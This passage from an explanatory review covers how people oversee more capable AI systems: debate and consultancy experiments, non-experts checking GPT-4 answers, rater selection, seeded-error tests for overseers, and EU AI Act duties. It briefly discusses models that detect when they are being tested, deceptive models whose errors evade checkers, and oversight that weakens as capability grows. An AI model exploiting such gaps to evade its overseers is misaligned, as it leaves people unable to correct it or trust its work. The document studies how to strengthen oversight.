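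A sense of what is implausible can help with questions the overseer can't answer. In Yaniv's experiments on historical dates, rejecting advice far from one's own estimate worked better for people who knew the subject. But experts mostly develop this sense by seeing other people's mistakes, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI systems will make unfamiliar kinds of errors. They imagine a research agent that builds a test of whether another model is pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The other model could tell from the name that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer may not think to check for it.

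Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some future research may even rest on arguments that people can't follow. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but it applies to experts as much as to lay people. They also point out that whole fields have been wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could test the idea, but an expert judging whether a powerful AI system is safe to release may have no safe way to test that judgment.

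### Oversight as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the difference in capability between the two sides. They borrowed the Elo score from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer has a rating of $E_O$ at some oversight task and the system has a rating of $E_S$, the overseer wins with probability

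$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_S-E_O)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. One rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%.

Skill at an oversight task is different from general capability, for which Engels and colleagues used models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' replies. They propose that the two are related by a line with a plateau at each end. Below some level of general capability $g_1$, a player is too weak to play at all, and small improvements make no difference. A toddler never wins at chess, and neither does a slightly cleverer toddler. Above a higher level $g_2$, the player has nothing left to learn, as with two perfect tic-tac-toe players, who always tie. In between, the task rating rises steadily:

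$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

The slope $\alpha$ measures how much task skill increases with each extra point of general capability. The lower plateau resembles the threshold that Irving and Askell suspected for debate, below which a judge would be too weak to benefit.

In the debate test, two AI models argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a third model read the transcript and picked a winner. The judges' ratings rose with their general capability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues had expected the flat trend because each persuasive debater faces a persuasive opponent. They estimated from these trends that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the overseer is 400 points weaker in general capability. The estimate assumes the best available chain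 of intermediate models, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one.

The 51.7% success rate is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by picking one of the debate's two sides at random, though it is much higher than the 9% that the same gap would imply in chess. The judges were AI models that differed in general capability, so the experiment doesn't show where the plateaus are for people or how far subject knowledge could make up for a gap. On one of the four question sets, the judges' ratings hardly rose with capability.

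### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic reported more encouraging results with people. Participants who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than they or the model did alone. The researchers thought strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. If so, a person might be able to supervise a system that knows more than they do just by questioning it well.

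In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. In 399 conversations about these, participants whose final answer was right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. Participants were most accurate when they sent no messages. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer, and data from a repeat of the study with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

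Recchia and colleagues think that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This would let the pair outperform either one alone, even if the person never detected an error in the model's reasoning. In the table above, the benefit nearly disappears when the model is right 99% of the time.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably ask more when a question is hard, so long conversations would tend to end in wrong answers even if asking helped. The explanation also doesn't cover Bowman's other task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. Few could have known those answers beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and result. Riedl and Weidmann, however, found a small gain in ChatBench that neither partner's own knowledge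 easily explains. Questioning a model may therefore help somewhat, but the 2022 results are weaker evidence for it than they first seemed.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could check answers in subjects they didn't know. They recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers had written or reworded the questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting them into a search engine.

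Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read a detailed answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, and revised their probabilities. They knew only that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and gave their final probabilities. About half also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

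GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Final accuracy was 73% for participants who saw the research questions and 74% for those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Both groups would have done at least as well by copying GPT-4's answers, without spending about 16 hours per person on research.

Participants had little knowledge of their own. Before they saw GPT-4's answer, their average log-odds corresponded to a probability of about 54% for the right answer, which is close to guessing. By the end, that probability rose to 76% in the group with research questions and 79% in the other group.

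The research questions may even have done harm. Both groups moved toward GPT-4's wrong answers about equally, but the group with research questions moved less toward its right ones. The harm appeared only among the first 67 participants, whose accuracy was 72% with the questions and 74% without. The other 39 showed no significant difference, so the early result may be due to chance.

Subject experts later reviewed the six research questions for each of the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong. Every problem had at least one question that seemed likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer, but on average only 39% of the questions seemed likely to. Among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, 55% did. Part of a specialist's expertise is recognizing which questions will settle a problem. A freelancer with no legal training and 20 minutes could easily spend all of that time on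 a question that led nowhere.

### Why confidence in wrong answers rose

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and still more confident after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was larger when the answer was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and favor information that supports what one already believes. Many participants said they found nothing to contradict GPT-4 and took this as a sign that it was correct.

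The earlier formula for checking implies that finding no error is good evidence for an answer only if the overseer would probably have found an error if there were one. The table applies the formula to an AI system that is right 75% of the time and an overseer who never objects to a right answer.

| Chance of finding an error if there is one | Probability that the answer is right after a search finds nothing |
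|---|---|
| 10% | 77% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% |

A surgeon might be in the last row on a question about surgery. Most of the freelancers were probably nearer the first row, so finding no error should have barely changed their confidence in the answer. An expert does learn something from finding no error, and this may be the most useful thing that domain skill adds to checking.

An overseer can reasonably become more confident in an answer that turns out to be wrong. For example, an overseer might start out 75% confident in each answer and have a 50% chance of finding an error if there is one. Their confidence rises to 86% if they find no error and drops to zero if they find one, so their average confidence in wrong answers falls to 43%. An overseer who weighs the evidence correctly should become less confident in wrong answers on average, whatever their chance of finding an error. The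 participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they were either misreading the evidence or finding misleading evidence.

The rise could have causes other than confirmation bias. There were only 12 wrong answers, and easily found web pages may have supported some of them. One participant wrote that the research had settled nothing and that they had leaned toward the AI because it is right "more often than not". Deferring in this way is sensible when the AI is right 75% of the time. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from seeing it first.

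### Domain experience in the experiment

Recchia and colleagues also asked participants whether they had experience with medicine, law, or constructed languages, and whether they had native-level English. None of the four predicted the probability that participants assigned to correct answers (p ≥ 0.26). The test was weak, so this is only weak evidence that domain skill doesn't help people check an AI's answers.

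The analysis recorded experience as yes or no, so a medical receptionist and a surgeon might count the same. It also tested whether people with medical experience did better across all 48 questions, including those about law and Lojban, rather than on surgery alone. If surgery made up a quarter of the questions and medical experience improved accuracy only on those, by 12 points, the overall improvement would be 3 points. The analysis excluded nine people who didn't answer the questions about experience. The result is compatible with a large advantage for real experts in their own field, and Recchia and colleagues note that their findings may not hold for expert judges.

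### Habits that might make checking work better

One habit the experiment suggests for an overseer is to commit to a view before reading the AI's answer, so that the answer can't shape it. All participants in the main experiment did this by giving a probability first, yet their confidence in wrong answers still rose. A first guess at 54% may be too weak to keep someone from being swayed by a detailed argument, and someone with real knowledge might benefit more from committing first. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it doesn't show whether the step helped.

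Another habit is to look for evidence against the answer. In the closest test, a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four difficult questions with a language model. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who saw the arguments 73%, and people who didn't 69%. Only the last figure was significantly below the model's. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper on this experiment, reports that the arguments improved accuracy in the cases where the model was wrong. Reading the case against an answer may help people catch errors, although it did not let them outperform the model. Participants were given the arguments, so the result is weaker evidence about people who have to find the opposing case themselves.

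A third habit is to treat a search that finds no error as weak evidence that the answer is right, unless the search was likely to find an error if there was one. Neither experiment tested this. Researchers could ask some overseers to write down, before they begin, what they would expect to find if the answer were wrong, and compare them with overseers who research as they like. Overseers who can't name anything learn that their search is unlikely to be informative, and can send the case to a specialist instead.

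### Human judges of AI debates

In a debate, one debater supplies the opposing case, so the judge doesn't have to find it. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single advisor argues for an answer the experimenters assign. That answer is right only half of the time, so a judge who always agrees will score 50%. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan's team also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

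A real AI advisor usually argues for the answer it favors and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues call this arrangement open consultancy. They knew of no published test in which people judging a leading model had done better with a scalable oversight method than with open consultancy. Their own methods did not outperform it either, but they did not try a full debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people online with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single consultant fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The consultant did the most harm when it argued against the beliefs of people with mainstream views. Their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, even though their initial beliefs had been more accurate than average for judges in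 that situation.

These experiments vary the procedure or the judges' beliefs but don't compare lay judges with experts in the subject, so it is unknown how much domain skill helps a person judge a debate. Tests with AI judges are cheaper to run but may not answer the question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate affected human and AI judges differently. It pushed Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, further toward whatever belief the researchers had induced. In one version, the model's accuracy as a judge rose 7.6 points when the induced belief was sound and fell 9.1 points when it was false.

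There is also little evidence for Irving and Askell's hope that some judges are consistently better than others. In the COVID-19 study, participants judged about nine debates each, which is far too few to rank them. A person whose true accuracy is 70% would typically score between 55% and 85% on nine debates.

The 48 questions in Recchia's main experiment provide better evidence, and they suggest that participants differed little. In the statistical model, someone one standard deviation above the average participant would end up assigning right answers a probability of about 82%, compared with 72% for someone one standard deviation below. For questions one standard deviation easier or harder than average, the figures are 89% and 59%. Participants' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points. Luck alone would produce about 6 if everyone had a 74% chance of being right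 on every question.

This doesn't rule out "superjudges". The questions differed in difficulty, which reduces the share of the variation that luck accounts for, so skill may explain some of the rest. The participants were also a narrow group. All had completed a short version of the task beforehand, few knew the subjects, and most of their final answers probably followed the same advisor. Larger differences might appear among people with more varied expertise, or on questions where the advisor is wrong more often.

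### Where people still have an advantage

Domain experts can still add something if they are better than AI systems at some part of the work. One such part may be judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored the proposals for each topic, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher strongly preferred one over the other, and an AI system has to predict the preferred proposal.

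Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred proposals would lead to better research. If researchers share a mistaken idea of what works, a model that lacks it will lose points. Baig and colleagues also selected pairs that people tend to agree on. Estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion and reached 68% after discussion when they kept only strong preferences. Because the sample is small, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different topics, which implies that it got only about 4 of the remaining 18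 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

Other tests of research judgment favor AI. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses in which AI now beats a human expert baseline at directing its own research. Such a baseline can be demanding. In *TasteVal* (2026), for example, 24 researchers with relevant experience designed experiments, and the baseline for each task was the best of at least two human attempts. In their own test, Hall and Myers found that the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly don't choose better questions. An experienced researcher may therefore contribute more by deciding whether a question is worth asking than by reviewing a study's design.

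People who know a job well can recognize when an AI's work falls short of what the job requires. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its own employees. Someone who had never done those tasks might have accepted more of the work.

People can still catch some AI errors without any expertise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that should be easy for anyone, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers from 18 models. Extra reasoning helped the models much less with images than with text.

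The five best models still outscored individual people. They answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, while people scored 90.8% on the 136 original questions from which the researchers derived the rest. The comparison even favored people, because Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that some model got wrong and at least three of four people got right. The models' errors on these questions are useful to an overseer because they are easy to check. People typically needed about a minute to answer a question about an image, and a person who counts the mugs doesn't have to rely on the model's account of the picture.

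The human advantage also varies between visual tasks. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models answered 4.6% to 27.5% of the counting questions correctly, and no model got the right answer on 62% of them. The best model scored 45.3% on reading text in images. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra outscored people, by 94.2% to 87.2% on which objects are closer or further to the left and by 85.6% to 71.3% on whether objects lie within a given distance. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so this comparison is rough. Still, an overseer checking a model's description of a photograph has good reason to recount the objects and reread the labels, and less reason to overrule its judgment of distance.

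## Choosing and testing evaluators

Developers already screen the people who rate their models' answers, mostly by credentials and by how often candidates agree with other people's verdicts. These criteria are easy to check, but they don't show whether a candidate would notice a mistake by an AI system that knows more than they do.

### How developers choose raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes four criteria for choosing the contractors whose ratings helped train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which prompts and answers were sensitive, and about how to rank answers by quality. They also scored candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. The cutoffs were 75% agreement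 and a score of 6, but the researchers applied them loosely and made the final choice subjectively.

In 2022, a researcher could usually tell which of two summaries was better, so agreement with researchers was a reasonable stand-in for accuracy. Agreement also measured whether candidates followed instructions, which changed during the project. Contractors put helpfulness first when rating answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

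More recent projects often rely on credentials. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compared AI systems with professionals from 44 occupations. The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Other professionals from the same occupations graded the results, spent over an hour on each comparison, and agreed with one another 71% of the time. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026), a science benchmark, recruited 42 international olympiad medalists or national coaches and 45 researchers, from doctoral candidates to professors, to write and review questions. Writing and reviewing questions is a different job from finding an error in an AI system's answer.

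Some projects also test candidates on rating itself. The team behind *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, chose raters from 70 applicants by their consistency with reference ratings, the clarity of their reasons and their knowledge of the subject. For *MENLO* (2025), which covers the quality of AI writing in 47 languages, raters had to match 80% of the researchers' own labels or go through training again. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, required a master's degree, a score of 85 out of 100 on a closed-book test, and a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 on 50 practice items. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

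$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.75 means the rater matched 87.5% of the reference labels.

Developers can also remove raters after hiring them. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) required raters to have a bachelor's degree in the subject and let a separate team exclude them for failing attention checks or agreeing too little with other raters. The table shows what each kind of criterion measures.

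| Criterion | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees, medals, years of experience | Knowledge of the subject | Failure to notice errors in other people's work |
| Quiz on the guidelines | Understanding of the instructions | Poor judgment where the guidelines don't settle the case |
| Attention checks | Whether the person is reading | Errors that careful readers overlook |
| Agreement with reference labels | Accuracy, if the labels are right | Errors that the people who wrote the labels overlooked |
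| Agreement with other raters | Consistency | Mistakes that raters share |
| Written reasons | Whether a verdict rests on good grounds | Bad reasons that also convince the grader |

### Why agreement can reward shared mistakes

Screening evaluators by how often they agree with an existing panel can exclude the more accurate candidate. Suppose a panel of raters picks the better of two AI answers 80% of the time. One candidate is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the panel. This candidate and the panel are both right on 72% of pairs and both wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74%. A second candidate is right only 80% of the time, but the panel shares three quarters of their mistakes. This candidate and the panel are both right on 75% of pairs and both wrong on 15%, so they agree on 90%. A cutoff of 75% agreement would exclude the first candidate and admit the second.

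This can't happen if the panel is nearly always right. If the panel were right 98% of the time, the better candidate would agree with it on 88% of pairs and the worse one on at most 82%. But when an AI system is more capable than every rater, many of its remaining errors will be ones that most raters overlook. Someone who notices such an error will disagree with the rest of the panel and look unreliable.

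An AI system's verdicts are not necessarily a good standard for testing evaluators. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 language models with human raters on 20 datasets and warned that people and models may agree only because they have similar biases. On graded ratings, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features. If so, an employer who screened candidates by their agreement with a model might turn away experts.

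Developers can improve agreement by discussing difficult cases. *Thomson* (2026) recommends a practice batch full of edge cases, with a neutral expert to settle disputes that two annotators can't resolve. This can clear up vague guidelines, but it won't reveal an error that nobody disputes. Measuring agreement is a good way to find careless or confused raters. To find raters who catch errors, an employer needs answers whose correctness doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, such as computer-checked results or answers with mistakes the employer planted.

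### A work-sample test for overseers

A work-sample test has candidates do a small part of the job. For overseers, this means judging a set of AI answers that includes seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted to measure whether someone catches them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends seeded errors for testing human checkers when natural errors are too rare. Software testers already plant faults in programs, and nuclear reactor operators practice on simulated emergencies. The test below applies the same idea to AI oversight. It is a proposal, and no study described here has shown that it predicts job performance.

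The tester begins with questions that candidates haven't seen and answers that specialists have verified. In half of the answers, the tester plants one error and records where it is. The errors should range from subtle to obvious, because a test that everyone passes or everyone fails can't rank candidates. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers and found that most systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant.

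Some of the errors planted to test an evaluator should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all pieces of information deleted from a paper. People might also find it harder to notice a missing control group than a wrong number, though Litvak didn't test people.

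Each candidate first answers a question alone and states how confident they are. The tester then shows them the AI's answer and working. The candidate accepts or rejects the answer, states their confidence in that verdict, and gives a reason. If they reject a flawed answer, their reason should identify the faulty step. A grader who doesn't know who wrote the reason checks it against the record of the planted error, since a candidate who rejected the answer for an unrelated reason may just have been lucky. If the job doesn't involve answering questions before seeing the AI's answer, some items should skip that step, because answering first might change how people read the AI's answer.

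The tester then scores discrimination ($d'$), response bias ($c$) and calibration separately, because a single percentage would combine faults that need different remedies. The tester calculates the first two from the shares of wrong and right answers that the candidate rejected, and calibration from the candidate's confidence in their own answers.

In an invented example, Dora and Emil take a test with 100 questions. The AI's answers to 50 of them contain seeded errors.

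| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers right | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Average confidence in own answers | 63% | 85% |
| Flawed answers rejected | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Right answers rejected | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Faulty steps correctly identified | 27 | 8 |
| Discrimination ($d'$) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Response bias ($c$) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Calibration score, in points | −3 | −25 |

Dora catches 30 of the AI's 50 errors and Emil catches 20, although they have the same subject knowledge and each rejects 35 answers. An employer who looked only at subject knowledge or overall reliance on the AI would consider them equal.

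The difference would matter more at work. Suppose each reviews 10,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and keeps the same rejection rates. Dora would send 1,100 answers to a specialist, of which 120 would be wrong. Emil would send 3,020, of which 80 would be wrong. The specialist would find an error in about one of every nine answers from Dora and one of every 38 from Emil.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

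Dora's lead of ten errors could partly be luck. To tell two catch rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each person needs to see about

$$n = \frac{z^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

errors. With $z=1.96$, the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, telling 40% from 60% takes 46 errors per person. At an error rate of 2%, a candidate would have to review about 2,300 ordinary AI answers to meet 46 errors, and someone would have to verify all of those answers to know which were wrong.

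Even 46 errors give only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. For an 80% chance, $z$ rises to 2.80 and each person needs about 94 errors, or 4,700 ordinary answers. Comparing one candidate with a fixed standard takes about half as many errors, because only one of the two rates is uncertain. For example, an employer needs about 47 errors for an 80% chance of detecting that a candidate with a true catch rate of 60% is better than a 40% standard.

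The test also needs right answers, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan calculate that if an overseer catches half of the errors and rejects 5% of right answers, a test with 100 flawed and 100 right answers would measure their $d'$ with a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of right answers to 400 lowers the standard error to 0.16. Dora and Emil differ by about two standard errors in their catch rates but by more than three in $d'$, because Emil also rejects more right answers.

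Such a test can take a long time. If each answer took an hour to judge, as the comparisons in GDPval did, 200 answers would take a candidate five weeks of full-time work. Shorter answers would help, and so would a brief first round that removes the weakest candidates.

An employer who picks the top scorers from a large group should also test them again. Suppose 100 candidates each have a true catch rate of 50% and face 50 seeded errors. The luckiest candidate would typically score about 68%. A second test with new errors would show whether the high scorers are skilled or were lucky.

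### When errors are rare

A test in which half of the answers are wrong needs far fewer items than one in which errors are rare, but it may overstate how many errors people will catch at work. In studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly, it seems, because they become quicker to conclude that nothing is there. The effect may not be the same size when people read an AI's argument.

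A change in cutoff alone could cause a large drop in the share of errors caught. At a 2% error rate, Dora might notice that most of her objections were mistaken and start rejecting only 1% of right answers instead of 10%. If her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed the same, she would then catch only 21% of errors instead of 60%.

People may also check less carefully when they expect few errors, and this can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts with at most one wrong figure. The instructions valued each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine.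 The experiment did not test people, but it shows why a catch rate depends on the expected error rate as well as on skill.

Employers can handle this by testing in two stages. The first is a screening test with many seeded errors, which measures discrimination. Discrimination should depend less on the error rate than the cutoff does. The second is to seed occasional errors in ordinary work, which measures how many errors people catch when they aren't expecting them. An overseer who reviews 100 answers a day, two of them with seeded errors, will produce 46 results in 23 working days. A team of 20 will produce 40 results a day, which will soon show whether the whole team has become less careful.

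If 2% of the advisor's answers are naturally wrong, planting two more errors per 100 answers doubles the error rate overseers see, which might make them more careful than usual. The employer has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them or uses the verdicts for training. It should also tell overseers that it plants errors, without saying where, because they may feel deceived if they find out later.

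### FindTheFlaws

Specialists need a long time to write verified answers and plausible errors, so an existing collection could help. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five public datasets of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts checked the correct solutions and marked the errors in most of the flawed ones. They labeled individual sentences in the law, surgery and Lojban material. The datasets are meant for evaluating AI models and oversight methods, but an employer could use similar material to test people.

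Recchia and colleagues separately scored the ability to recognize that a solution is flawed and the ability to identify the error. Some models were good at recognizing flawed solutions but much worse at identifying the errors. One clinician judged 222 AI solutions to difficult medical questions and identified the error in 34% of the 160 flawed ones. The best model identified it in 80%.

The clinician had an F1 score of 0.55 at telling right solutions from flawed ones, compared with 0.94 for the best model. F1 combines the share of right solutions that a person accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Someone who accepted every solution would have scored 0.44, only a little below the clinician. This result comes from one clinician, and a group might have done better, but it shows that medical credentials don't guarantee skill at finding an AI's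 medical errors.

People had particular trouble spotting bad reasoning that led to a right conclusion. In one set of arguments about computer programs, each argument gave the right verdict on the program but misdescribed its faults. Human experts identified the problem in only 26% of these arguments, and the best model in 40%. Experts often disagreed about what the problem was, so some cases may be ambiguous. A work-sample test could include a few clearer cases to identify raters who check only the conclusion and would therefore reward bad reasoning.

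An employer shouldn't use the public datasets unchanged for hiring, because candidates could look up the answers. The datasets would work better as practice material or as a model for new test items.

### Objections to seeded-error tests

Seeded errors may not resemble the mistakes of a more capable model. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are partly artificial and that a deceptive model might make different ones. A tester can reduce this problem by using a model's real mistakes, as the medical dataset does, or by asking a strong model for wrong answers and keeping those that experienced reviewers accept as correct. The employer can later check whether people who caught more seeded errors also caught more of the real errors discovered since. A high score is evidence only about known kinds of error, because no test can include a kind that nobody has discovered.

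The hardest questions in a subject may have no reliable answers to test candidates against, but testers can use questions that specialists can answer and candidates can't. This creates a knowledge gap similar to the one between an overseer and a stronger AI. Testers can also take a computer-checked proof, introduce an error into one step, and see whether candidates find it.

A test's answer key may contain mistakes, as Ansari and colleagues found with physics benchmarks. For FrontierScience, Wang and colleagues discarded questions on which the writer and reviewer couldn't agree. This makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it removes disputed questions, where good judgment may matter most. A tester can instead ask specialists to recheck the key whenever a candidate gives a good reason for rejecting an answer marked as right, so that candidates don't lose marks for noticing mistakes.

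An evaluator who scores well in one subject may not do well in another, or with the next version of the AI. Employers can retest evaluators when the subject or the AI changes, as regulators already require in other professions. According to Gan and Gan, reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and must pass an operating test every year. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days.

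Retesting also matters because using AI may weaken people's skills. Gan and Gan cite an observational study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. An overseer who is supposed to take over when an automated checker fails should therefore also take the test without that checker.

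Selection may also narrow the range of values that influence an AI system. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which groups they could identify sensitive speech. D2VBench required raters to have "no obvious value biases", a criterion that depends on someone's judgment of which values count as biases.

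One remedy is to use the work-sample test only to choose raters for questions with factual answers, because a high score on a test of factual errors is no reason to give someone more influence over questions of value. A developer could select people who are good at noticing that a medical answer gives the wrong dose, and ask a much broader group how bluntly a chatbot should deliver bad news. Some judgments involve both facts and values, since a rater may have to weigh an answer's accuracy against its tact.

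### Selection, training and pay

Selection improves a team only if candidates differ in lasting ways. Suppose candidates' true catch rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If an employer tests each candidate on 46 seeded errors and hires the top quarter, the average catch rate of those hired would be about 10 points higher than that of all candidates. If the standard deviation were only 3 points, the gain would be about 1.4 points, because luck would determine most of the ranking. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers differed little in accuracy, so the smaller gain may be more realistic for people without expertise in the subject.

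Training can help everyone on a team, but it seems to improve calibration more easily than metacognitive sensitivity. Gan and Gan cite a review that found training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and overlook problems it doesn't flag. Experts showed this bias too. But in medical education, simulations with repeated practice have produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills.

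The most promising training for overseers is probably practice on realistic errors with quick feedback, rather than a lecture about overreliance. To compare training with selecting people who are already good at catching errors, an employer could randomly train half of a group of candidates and test everyone at least twice on new errors. If training raises the average score by 10 points and the ranking changes completely between tests, training is the better investment. If the same people score highest each time, the employer can select first and then train those it hires.

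Pay can change how carefully people check and how readily they object. Paying by the number of answers reviewed rewards quick approval, and paying for agreement with other raters rewards guessing what they will say. A bonus for each seeded error caught, with no penalty for false alarms, rewards rejecting everything. If the bonus is $B$ and the penalty for rejecting a right answer is $L$, an overseer who wants to maximize their pay should reject an answer when its probability of being wrong is above

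$$\frac{L}{B+L}$$

A $9 bonus for rejecting a wrong answer and a $1 penalty for rejecting a correct one would encourage people to reject any answer that they think has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. This works only if they can estimate that chance. The paid items must also contain a realistic proportion of wrong answers, or people will learn the wrong cutoff. In advice experiments, paying for accuracy reduced but did not eliminate people's neglect of advice, so pay is unlikely to replace selection or training.

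The employer's incentives also matter. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organization that bore all of the harm from missed errors kept enough expertise to catch 50% of errors when its automated checker failed, while one that bore 30% of the harm kept enough to catch 23%. These figures come from a theoretical model, not from measurements of real organizations.

### Legal requirements for overseers

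Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will require organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Overseers need authority because recognizing an error doesn't prevent harm if they can't reject the answer. Article 14 will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias.

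These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new start dates of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes.

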